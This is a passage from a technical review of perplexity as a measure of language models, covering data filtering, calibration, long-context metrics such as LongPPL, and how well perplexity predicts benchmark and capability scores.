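Pruning also partly selected text by domain. On The Pile, keeping the high-perplexity half nearly doubled the share of web pages and cut the shares of scientific papers and program code by two-thirds or more. The reference model must have assigned relatively low perplexity to most of those papers and programs, so high perplexity did not simply mark the most technical text. The score on symbolic problem-solving fell in all four comparisons, only slightly for the smaller models but by 2.0 and 1.1 points for the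 larger ones. The loss of code and scientific text is a plausible reason, though Ankner and colleagues leave the effect on related tasks to future work.

The meaning of a high score also depends on the reference model's training. Older filters used a model trained on a small, carefully chosen collection, so high perplexity meant that a document was unlike that collection. Ankner and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the data they were filtering, so they interpret high perplexity as a sign of difficulty. Neither kind of filter measures writing quality. If Yang's average gap applied to a standard-English document with a perplexity of 20, its African American English version would score about 35. A filter with a cut-off of 30 would keep only one of the two versions, although they have the same content.

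Filters that don't use perplexity can have the same fault. Some developers train a classifier to separate sources they consider high quality, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) warns that such classifiers may remove good writing in dialects and colloquial language. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that the quality these classifiers detect is close to similarity of style or domain.

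Much of the benefit of perplexity filtering may come from token frequencies alone. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's perplexity is unreliable on noisy or out-of-domain text, which is the text a filter has to judge. They instead filtered documents by the average and spread of their token frequencies, without using a model. This gave the best average score of the methods they compared on 20 tests, and it took less than a thousandth of the time of perplexity filtering.

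Filtering also matters less with more computing power. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares several cleaning steps that keep between 13% and about 50% of the text in a large web collection. With enough computing power, training on the unfiltered collection gave the best results. The steps used cleaning rules and a quality classifier rather than perplexity, but the finding undermines the assumption that models learn nothing from text a filter rejects.

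*A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) describes a method that calculates perplexity on many domains and measures how strongly it correlates with errors on a chosen benchmark. The developer then selects training text from the domains with strong correlations, whether the text is easy or hard to predict.

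## Confidence, correctness and averaging

A model may have lower perplexity than another but be right less often, even when both are scored on the same text with the same tokenizer and context length. Perplexity depends on both how often a model's predictions are right and how confident they are, and a confident mistake raises it much more than a less confident one. It also averages over every token, so good predictions on thousands of easy tokens can hide a failure on the few that matter.

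### Accuracy and confidence in one score

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its own top prediction. If a model gives "blue" 0.7, "green" 0.2 and everything else 0.1 in total, its confidence is 0.7, whichever word comes next. Accuracy is the share of positions at which the top prediction is right. A model is calibrated if the two agree, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.7 are right. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a stricter condition, full calibration, which covers the whole vocabulary. A model is fully calibrated if, across all the contexts where it gives the same set of probabilities, the next tokens occur in exactly those proportions.

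A calibrated model can still predict poorly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a model is fully calibrated if it ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency.

The simplest way to see how accuracy and confidence combine is a task with two possible answers and a model whose confidence never varies. If its accuracy is a and its confidence is c, it gives the correct answer probability c when it is right and 1 − c when it is wrong, so

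L = −a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Loss when right (nats) | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Loss when wrong (nats) | 2.303 | 4.605 |
| Average loss (nats) | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Perplexity | 1.384 | 1.393 |

F makes 7 mistakes per hundred answers and E makes 10, but each of F's mistakes adds twice as much to the total log loss, and F has the worse perplexity.

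Whether E's lower perplexity makes it the better model depends on the use. F is better for someone who uses only the top answer. But F would mislead someone who uses the probabilities, for example to decide how many answers a person should check, because it assigns its answers 99% probability and gets 93% of them right. E would also compress the answers into a slightly smaller file.

*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss into two parts. Calibration error is the part we could remove by replacing each of the model's probabilities with the frequency at which it turns out to be right. Refinement error is the rest, and it measures how well the model separates the possible answers. E has no calibration error, so its whole loss of 0.325 is refinement error. Replacing F's 0.99 with 0.93 would reduce its loss by 0.078, which is its calibration error,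 and leave a refinement error of 0.254, much lower than E's. In the terms used for the entropy floor, a model's excess loss is its calibration error plus the information in the context that it fails to use.

### Equal-perplexity curves

Veličković and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, calculated how much more accurate a model has to become to justify an increase in confidence. They set the old and new losses equal and solved for the new accuracy. If the old loss is L and the new confidence is c′, the accuracy that gives the same perplexity is

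a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln(c′))

Plotting a′ against c′ gives a curve of equal perplexity. A model above the curve has a lower perplexity than the original model, and one below it has a higher perplexity. For model E, the formula gives these values:

| New confidence | Accuracy needed to match model E's perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 92.6% |
| 0.90 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 | 90.7% |
| 0.99 | 93.1% |
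| 0.999 | 95.3% |

F, at 93.0%, falls just short. As confidence approaches 1, the required accuracy approaches 100%, because the logarithm changes very quickly near zero.

Veličković and colleagues drew two sets of these curves. In the first, the original model does no better than chance, and many increases in confidence require accuracy to rise by more than 5 to 10 percentage points to keep perplexity from rising. For example, a model that is right half the time with a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.714. One that is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.778, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity. In the second set, the original model has a confidence of 0.6, and an accurate model can lower its perplexity by becoming more confident even if it becomes less accurate. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6 has a loss of 0.551, while one with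 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.85 has a loss of 0.509.

They conclude that perplexity tends to favour less confident predictors, but their second set of curves shows that it can also favour more confident ones. Perplexity penalises any mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and it penalises overconfidence more than an equal degree of underconfidence. At 90% accuracy, a confidence of 0.81 adds 0.03 nats to the lowest possible loss, while a confidence of 0.99 adds 0.14.

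The curves show the mechanism but not how large the effect is in a language model. A real model's confidence varies from token to token. It also divides probability among thousands of tokens, so when its top prediction is wrong, the correct token may have a probability far below 1 − c. Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that often no single confidence value fits both a model's loss and its accuracy on real data.

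### A wrong copy with almost the same perplexity

Averaging causes a different problem. Veličković and colleagues study the task of repeating a string of 0s and 1s, so after 01010 and a stop mark, the correct output is 01010. They prove that a model that copies one long string confidently and correctly must copy some other string wrongly, with almost the same perplexity.

The proof relies on a theorem about Transformers, the design behind most large language models. In *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) showed that a small enough change to a Transformer's input cannot change its output much. For any tolerance ε, there is a fraction δ such that if two inputs have the same length and last token, and differ in at most a fraction δ of their positions, the probabilities the model gives to each possible next token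 differ by at most ε. The theorem covers models that read from left to right and have a "compact" positional encoding, meaning that the numbers marking each token's position stay within fixed bounds however long the input is. Most common positional encodings meet this condition.

The argument then has four steps.

1. Take a string α that the model copies correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than one half.
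2. Make α longer than 1/δ bits and flip one of them to get a new string, β. The two inputs now differ in less than a fraction δ of their positions.
3. By the continuity theorem, the model's probabilities hardly change. Given β, it still outputs α, which is wrong at the flipped bit.
4. Compare the losses. The model has a large loss on the flipped bit of β and almost the same loss as before on every other bit. Dividing by the length N makes the large loss negligible when N is large.

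If γ is 0.001 and we ignore the tiny changes that the theorem allows, the loss on α is 0.0010 nats per bit. On β, the flipped bit has a loss of 6.9 nats, which raises the average to 0.0079 nats per bit for a string of 1,000 bits and 0.0011 for one of 100,000. The two perplexities converge as the strings get longer, although one copy is right and the other is wrong.

Besides the compact encoding, the proof assumes that the model always outputs its most probable bit and that the usual minimum probability limits the loss on the flipped bit. Its most demanding assumption is that the model copies α at every length without losing confidence. Veličković and colleagues also score each bit after the model's own earlier outputs, whereas ordinary perplexity scores it after the true text. The theorem shows that strings like β exist, but not how often they occur in a test set. The length at which the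 problem starts depends on δ, which varies between models.

In this task, a model must be highly confident to copy long strings reliably. If it samples its output at random, the chance of at least one error in copying α is at most N × γ, so with γ = 0.001 the bound is weak for strings longer than a few hundred bits. The model therefore needs a very small γ, which also makes the perplexity of β very low. Training may not fix the error either. Veličković and colleagues show that, as the loss on α approaches zero, so does the training signal from β.

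Pasten and colleagues tested whether real models are as insensitive as the theorem implies. They had several open models continue a string of 190 zeros and 100 altered copies of it for each number of changed symbols. With one symbol changed, every model predicted the same next token as for the original string. With nine changed, only two models ever predicted a different one. Zero is a reasonable guess after such a string, so this insensitivity is not necessarily an error. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect, and changes near the beginning had almost none. The models became much more sensitive when the researchers scaled the attention scores, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, by the logarithm of the input length. The limit may therefore be weaker for some designs.

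Veličković and colleagues checked the copying result on a Transformer that they trained on strings of up to 16 bits, and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. α was a string of zeros, and β was the same string with a 1 at the end. In both models, the outputs for α and β converged as the strings got longer, and so did the log-perplexities. The probability of correctly copying α stayed high, while the probability of correctly copying β collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes predicted a line break or the end of its turn too early. Veličković and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model's failure to count, and say it doesn't affect the overall trends. Long runs of identical digits are unusual text, so the check supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it affects perplexity on ordinary documents.

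An evaluator who checked the loss on each bit would find the error immediately, because one bit in β has a loss thousands of times as high as the others.

### The parity experiment

Veličković and colleagues used the parity task to see how often choosing a model by perplexity leads to the wrong choice in practice. The model reads a string of bits and has to output 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. The rule is simple, but Transformers struggle to apply it to strings longer than those in their training data.

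The researchers trained a Transformer for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy of it, called a checkpoint, every 100 steps. They measured each checkpoint's micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each example has one label, on held-out strings of the same lengths as the training strings and on 128-bit strings. They also measured the average entropy of the model's output probabilities, which is low when the model is confident.

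On strings like the training data, the correlation between log-perplexity and the score was −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to which checkpoint was better. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with lower perplexity tended to have lower scores. The checkpoint with the best score on long strings had one of the worst perplexities there and one of the lowest entropies of all. Confidence had risen with accuracy on short strings, but on long strings some checkpoints were very confident without being right often enough to justify it.

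This is clear evidence that the reversal can happen, but weak evidence of how often it does. All the checkpoints came from one training setup on one artificial task, which the researchers chose because they expected confidence to exceed accuracy. The task has only two answers, so if most checkpoints were close to 50% accuracy on the long strings, much of the difference between their scores would be chance, and the correlation would be weak evidence of how perplexity ranks models that have learned something.

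### Key tokens and LongPPL

In ordinary documents, averaging can hide failures that matter much more than one wrong bit. Suppose 20 of a document's 2,000 tokens depend on something said many pages earlier, such as a name or figure.

| | Tokens | Model G (nats per token) | Model H (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens that depend on distant text | 20 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| All other tokens | 1,980 | 2.00 | 1.95 |
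| Whole document | 2,000 | 1.985 | 1.971 |
| Perplexity | | 7.28 | 7.17 |

H has lower perplexity than G because it predicts ordinary tokens slightly better. But it typically gives tokens that depend on distant text a probability of about 2%, compared with 61% for G, so it has hardly used the earlier pages.

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggests that perplexity may reflect only how well a model uses nearby text. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, investigated why. They used LongEval, a test in which the model reads a long list of named lines, each containing a number, and must give the number from one of them. Most of the answer repeats the wording of the question, and only the number requires the list. As the list grew from about 2,000 to 28,000 tokens, perplexity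 on the number was strongly correlated with accuracy in two models, while perplexity on the rest of the answer had almost no correlation with it.

In ordinary text, nobody has marked the tokens that depend on distant passages. Fang and colleagues find them with a second, strong model, the evaluator, by scoring each token twice, once with the full context and once with only the most recent K tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

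log P(token | full context) − log P(token | last K tokens) > 2

log P(token | full context) > −2

The first condition means that the full context makes the token more than 7.4 times as probable. The second requires a probability of at least 13.5% with the full context, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict whatever the context. A token whose probability rises from 5% to 60% meets both. On LongEval, the first measure alone separated the numbers from the rest of the answer with 85.6% accuracy, and the two measures together reached 98.2%. In a collection of long government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition.

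The researchers then calculated perplexity on the key tokens only and called the result LongPPL. They scored nine models on 50 of the government reports, each up to 32,000 tokens long, with K set to 4,096 and Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the evaluator. The table shows how the scores correlated with the models' results on three tests of long-document ability. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1, because lower perplexity should go with better results.

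| Test | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.18 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.24 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.27 | −0.84 |

Nine models is a small sample, but the difference is large and consistent across the three tests. A version that kept every token but gave more weight to those that gained from long context had a correlation of only −0.43 with LongBench, so discarding the other tokens seems to be important. When Fang and colleagues gave the key tokens more weight in training, accuracy on LongEval improved by up to 22%.

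LongPPL depends on its evaluator. The method worked about as well with an 8-billion-parameter evaluator, but it failed when each model selected its own key tokens. It also misses any token that requires distant text but is too hard for the evaluator to predict, because the second condition removes it.

The method does not help with short texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares measures for judging different styles of step-by-step reasoning. With Gemma 3 4B, the rank correlation was 0.82 for ordinary perplexity per token, but 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL. The reasoning texts were so short that few tokens could depend on distant context.

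Fang and colleagues argue that perplexity fails on long documents because it averages over the wrong tokens, not because log loss itself is flawed. Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging causes the copying problem, and say that LongPPL might avoid it by scoring far fewer tokens. But they don't think averaging is the whole explanation, because models E and F would be ranked the same way even on a single answer. LongPPL's strong correlations suggest that differences in confidence among those nine models were too small to upset the ranking. Larger differences could still upset it, because LongPPL uses log loss and would penalise an accurate but overconfident model.

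### Rescaling confidence

Evaluators can correct much of the effect of confidence after training. The usual method is temperature scaling, which raises all of a model's probabilities to the same power and then rescales them to add up to 1. The evaluator chooses the power that minimises the loss on held-out text. A power below 1 makes the model less confident, and a power above 1 makes it more confident. Scaling keeps the predictions in the same order, so accuracy does not change.

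Raising model F's probabilities to the power 0.56 and renormalising them lowers its confidence from 0.99 to 0.93. Its loss falls from 0.332 to 0.254 nats, below E's 0.325, so F, the more accurate model, now has the better perplexity. *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024) reports that temperature scaling and similar corrections can reverse which of two models looks better, and recommends tracking the loss after temperature scaling during development.

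Recalibrating base models usually reduces their loss on broad text only slightly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 public checkpoints from four model families, and the held-out loss fell by less than 0.34%. At a loss of 2 nats per token, that changes perplexity by less than 0.7%, which could alter only a very close ranking. In contrast, Model F's calibration error is 24% of its loss. A recalibration test detects only the errors that its correction can fix, so the true calibration error may be somewhat larger.

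There is good reason to expect base models to be well calibrated. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if rescaling a model's probabilities lowered the loss, training would already have moved in that direction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds, on only four sets of questions, that the calibration of base models extends to the meaning of their answers.

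This argument applies to models that have only been pretrained, on text like their training data. Kalai and colleagues explain that post-training may leave a model miscalibrated because it pursues other objectives. Berta and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can undo good calibration, because repeated passes over a small dataset push the model towards very high confidence that its accuracy on new text doesn't justify. Unfamiliar domains are also a risk, as the parity experiment shows. An average over broad text could hide serious overconfidence in a domain that makes up 1% of it.

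An evaluator comparing domains can therefore fit a separate temperature on part of each domain's text, then measure the loss on the rest before and after the correction. The reduction estimates how much of the gap between domains comes from misplaced confidence. The uncorrected loss still matters because it describes the model people will use.

Rescaling can't fix the copying problem. In the 1,000-bit example, the model predicts each bit of β with a confidence of 0.999 and gets 999 right. It is therefore perfectly calibrated on that string, and no change of temperature would lower its loss, even though the copy contains an error.

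Calibration does not make perplexity a measure of accuracy either. A third model on the two-answer task could be certain and always right on 78% of the questions and guess with a confidence of 0.5 on the other 22%. It would be calibrated, with an accuracy of 89% and a loss of 0.15 nats, less than half of model E's, although E is right more often. The third model's loss is lower because it separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. An evaluator with access to the full probabilities can also count how often the top token is right, with almost no extra computation, and report that figure beside the loss.

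## What perplexity predicts about performance on tasks

Evaluators use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to test language models on downstream tasks such as answering questions, writing code and solving problems. Across models of very different sizes, those with lower perplexity usually score higher on benchmarks. The link is weaker on single tasks and between models trained on different data, and weakest between two models with similar perplexity. Post-training also weakens this link, because it can raise a model's scores without changing the base model's perplexity.

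### Benchmark scores across many models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public models that differed in size, tokenizer and training data. They collected recent text in three areas and paired each area with benchmarks that need a similar ability. They measured bits per character, which, like bits per byte, can be compared across tokenizers. All the models were base models and had the same 1,900-token window.

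| Area | Text used to measure prediction | Benchmarks | Correlation with average score | Typical error of a straight-line fit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and common sense | Web pages | 5 | −0.94 | 1.9 |
| Coding | Code from GitHub, mainly Python | 3 | −0.94 | 4.0 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics papers | 4 | −0.95 | 3.1 |
| All three areas | All three texts | 12 | −0.93 | 3.1 |

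A correlation of −1 would put every model on a falling straight line, so these correlations are very strong. They depend on matching the text to the task. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with how well the models predicted web pages, the correlation weakened to −0.62 and the typical error rose to 8.9 points. In another test, models solved school maths problems by writing short programs. The correlation between their accuracy and bits per character was −0.73 on code, −0.79 on mathematics papers and −0.93 on the two combined.

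Three Qwen models scored higher in mathematics than expected from how well they predicted text. Their unusually low loss on the benchmark questions suggested that they had seen some of the questions in training, so Huang and colleagues left these models out of the fit. Leaving them out was reasonable, but someone who could not detect the problem would find a weaker correlation. The study covers only well-trained base models from 2024 or earlier, on tasks with short inputs.

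### Loss thresholds

Public models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show whether perplexity itself matters. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) instead trained more than 30 models of their own, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, using the same data, tokenizer and architecture for all of them. They tested the models on 12 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, and plotted each score against the training loss.

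Models with equal losses had about the same scores, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly. On eight of the tasks, including trivia questions and reading comprehension, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were examination questions and school maths problems in the two languages, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, a perplexity of about 9, and then their scores began to rise.

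A developer could therefore lower perplexity for a long time and see no improvement on a difficult task, and the flat part of the curve would not show when improvement would start. The value of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of text and this tokenizer, so it cannot be used to predict when another family of models will start solving such problems.

Simple arithmetic can make a smooth improvement in perplexity look sudden. Suppose a task counts as solved only if the model produces an exact answer of ℓ tokens, and the model's perplexity on those tokens is PP. The probability of producing the whole answer is then

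probability of success = PP^(−ℓ)

For a 20-token answer, lowering perplexity from 1.2 to 1.1 raises the probability of success from 3% to 15%. Lowering it to 1.05 raises the probability to 38%, and lowering it to 1.02 raises it to 67%. This effect can't fully explain the thresholds, because Du and colleagues also found them on multiple-choice examinations.

### Average scores and single tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, used perplexity to forecast the scores of larger models. They proposed that the average error rate follows

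error = ε − k × PP^(−γ)

where PP is now perplexity on general text, and ε, k and γ are constants estimated from small models. The exact-answer task is the special case in which ε and k are 1 and γ is the length of the answer.

Researchers trained 104 models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of text. They used models that took one-twentieth as much computation to train to predict the 6.9-billion-parameter models' average error on 17 tasks and their error on some single tasks. The table shows how far each prediction was from the true error rate, as a percentage of that rate.

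| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (school science) | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | HellaSwag (everyday events) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 82% |

If a model gets 20% of questions wrong, a prediction that is off by 82% would put its error rate at about 36% or 4%. The average across tasks is much easier to predict, probably because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. The accuracy of the best forecasts also depended partly on which models were included in the fit. Leaving out a 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the prediction error from 0.05% to 10.64%.

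Gadre and colleagues had chosen the 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one small model scored well above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined all 46 and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Many of these tasks were very hard for models of this size, so larger models might behave more predictably on some of them. Still, a developer can't assume the rule for the average holds for a particular task.

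### Changes in training data

In Du and colleagues' experiments, the agreement between models of different sizes depended on the models having the same training data. Lourie, Hu and Cho used Gadre and colleagues' models to show what can happen when the training data differ. They compared models trained on C4, which consists of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also includes code and other sources. The task was CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation about a passage.

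When perplexity was measured on C4, models trained on RedPajama did better on CoQA than models trained on C4 that had the same perplexity. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better at equal perplexity. The CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. A likely explanation is that training on code had lowered the RedPajama models' perplexity on code without making them better at answering questions about a passage. A comparison of two training collections at equal perplexity can therefore favour either one, depending on the text used to measure perplexity.

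The claim has held up much better for models trained on the same data. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. They cite a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, which found that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss had the same capabilities, even if they differed in size, architecture, training settings or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues assume this correspondence to compare model designs with little compute. Perplexity is therefore a reasonable way to choose between designs trained on the same data, but using it to choose between datasets is risky.

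### From token probabilities to multiple-choice accuracy

Even with the training data fixed, there are several steps between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines these steps for multiple-choice benchmarks.

1. Calculate the model's log loss on each possible answer to a question. Perplexity averages the log loss over a large body of text, whereas this step uses a few tokens in one particular context.
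2. Convert each log loss into a probability by taking e^(−loss). This leaves the order unchanged, so a model with a lower loss on the correct answer always gives it a higher probability.
3. Ignore every continuation that is not among the listed answers, and divide each answer's probability by their sum. The result for the correct answer now depends on the wrong answers too.
4. Select the answer with the largest share. The model gets 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and its accuracy is the average over all the questions.

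Schaeffer and colleagues applied these steps to five families of models on 12 benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the result at each step tracked the computing power used in training. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a rank correlation above 0.75 with computing power on about 90% of the questions. This share did not change after step 2, fell to about 40% after step 3, and fell further after step 4.

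Whether a model chooses the correct answer also depends on how it spreads probability over the wrong ones. In an invented example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers 0.2 each chooses correctly. If it instead gives one wrong answer 0.6, it chooses wrongly, although the probability of the correct answer is still 0.4. More training can even raise the probability of the correct answer while making the model choose a wrong one.

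| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| Probability of wrong answer 1 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| Probability of wrong answer 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Probability of wrong answer 3 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Log loss on the correct answer (nats) | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Correct answer's share of the four | 50% | 33% |
| Result | Right | Wrong |

The larger model might have learned that two of the answers are plausible replies to the question, but not which of them is true. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise together as computing power increases. For a given probability of the correct answer, the total probability of the wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

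This finding also affects how to interpret the loss thresholds. Du and colleagues checked that the thresholds were not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong by repeating the test with two measures that vary smoothly, one of which was the correct answer's share of the probability. The thresholds remained. But both measures also depend on the wrong answers, so the check rules out an artefact of step 4 but not one of step 3.

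Schaeffer and colleagues compared performance on individual questions with computing power instead of perplexity. Fluctuations on individual questions partly cancel when averaged over a whole benchmark, and more so over many benchmarks, which helps to reconcile their result with the accurate forecasts of average scores.

### Forecasting scores without using loss

Forecasts based on loss usually have two stages. The first predicts loss from the computing power used in training, and the second predicts accuracy from loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, all working at Apple, tried predicting accuracy directly. They used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted the formula

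−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. If α were 0.3, ten times the computing power would halve −log Q. A model's accuracy would rise from 5% to 22%, and further tenfold increases would take it to 47%, 69% and 83%. Under this formula, accuracy rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, as it does on many benchmarks.

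The researchers estimated the constants from smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of runs that used up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. The researchers attribute the difference to errors in the predicted loss carrying over into the predicted accuracy. The advantage may be smaller on harder tasks. Across all 12 of their benchmarks, the direct formula's average error was 4.7%, and on one coding test it was 13.4%.

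Loss still tracked accuracy closely among the models that Krajewski and colleagues had already trained, explaining more than 95% of the variation. The weakness was in extrapolating through two fitted curves. A developer who has a series of smaller training runs can therefore forecast benchmark scores without perplexity. Outsiders rarely know how much computing power a model used, so measured perplexity may still be the more practical guide for them.

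The direct formula also depends on the training data. Models trained on C4 alone, instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scored no better than chance on code and maths benchmarks.

### How far benchmarks are from training text

A high benchmark score is weaker evidence that a model handles unfamiliar material if the benchmark resembles the model's training text. Kim and colleagues tested whether this resemblance goes with higher accuracy, using UCE, their measure of how well the word frequencies in a training collection match those in a target text. They trained models of three sizes on four collections and scored them on ten benchmarks without worked examples. On every benchmark, models tended to be more accurate when the word frequencies in their training collection were closer to the benchmark's.

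The best collection varied with the benchmark. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, led on science and general knowledge. C4, an older collection considered lower in quality, beat it on four tests about everyday situations, where C4's word frequencies were closer to those in the questions.

Collections differ in much more than word frequency, so the researchers also selected documents within a single collection. They kept the fifth of FineWeb-Edu whose words best matched seven chosen benchmarks, and trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on equal amounts of either the selected text or randomly chosen text. The selection helped mainly on the seven targeted benchmarks, where average accuracy was 61.9% with the selected text and 59.1% with the random text. On four other benchmarks the averages were 43.4% and 42.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between training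 runs with random text.

Copied questions can explain only part of the effect. In another collection, DCLM, the same method raised accuracy on the seven benchmarks by 4.1 points, and by 3.4 points after the researchers removed documents that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark.

Accuracy on these benchmarks is probably connected to word frequency, because the usual scoring method takes the listed option that the model predicts best as its answer. Perplexity on web pages and benchmark accuracy therefore measure overlapping things, and a strong correlation between them is weak evidence about text or tasks unlike the training data. Kim and colleagues found that their measure failed to rank collections on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English, so word frequency leaves much unexplained. They worked mostly with small base models, and their results may not carry over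 to the harder tests that developers now give to post-trained models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A comparison of models released over several years needs a score that does not depend on one benchmark. On HellaSwag, models in the 2024 compression study already averaged more than 80%, which left little room to tell them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who took different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

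expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The two benchmarks in the table have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
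|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only benchmark scores. Models tested on several of the same benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is about 8 points. Epoch AI reports that the best closed models have led the best open-weight ones by the same amount on average since January 2026.

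A single scale is useful only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 between pairs from different categories. These correlations are high enough to make a single scale useful, but two models with the same score on it can still differ considerably on a particular test.

### Reasoning models with equal base perplexity

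The index let researchers ask how much recent progress came without any improvement in perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov (2026) studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Developers post-train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The models' weights are public, so Ivanov could run the base model behind each one.

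He fitted a linear formula to their index scores:

ECI = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

He adjusted log-perplexity for differences between tokenizers and measured it on text written after every model's training cutoff. The formula explained 90% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). The constant c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models have equally good base models, the formula predicts that the one released a year later will score 6.9 points higher.

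At that rate, a difference of 18 months corresponds to about 10 points. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, 10 points would take a model from 50% to about 90%. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. The gain at fixed perplexity was therefore 52% as fast as overall progress (confidence interval 35% to 75%).

Ivanov repeated the analysis with three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous sources), each drawn from three datasets. The models ranked similarly on all three mixes, and the estimated yearly gain was also similar. Perplexities on single datasets agreed less closely, so a comparison based on one dataset is less reliable.

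The R² of 0.90 is for perplexity and release date together, so it does not show how much perplexity explains alone. The two are probably correlated, since later models tend to have better base models, and their effects are hard to separate with only nineteen models. Release date is a proxy for everything else that changed, including post-training methods, longer reasoning and training aimed at particular benchmarks.

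Using recent text may bias the estimate downwards. More has changed since older models were trained, which raises their perplexity on new text. Some of the improvement from later methods could therefore look like an effect of lower perplexity, and the true gain at fixed perplexity could be more than 6.9 points a year.

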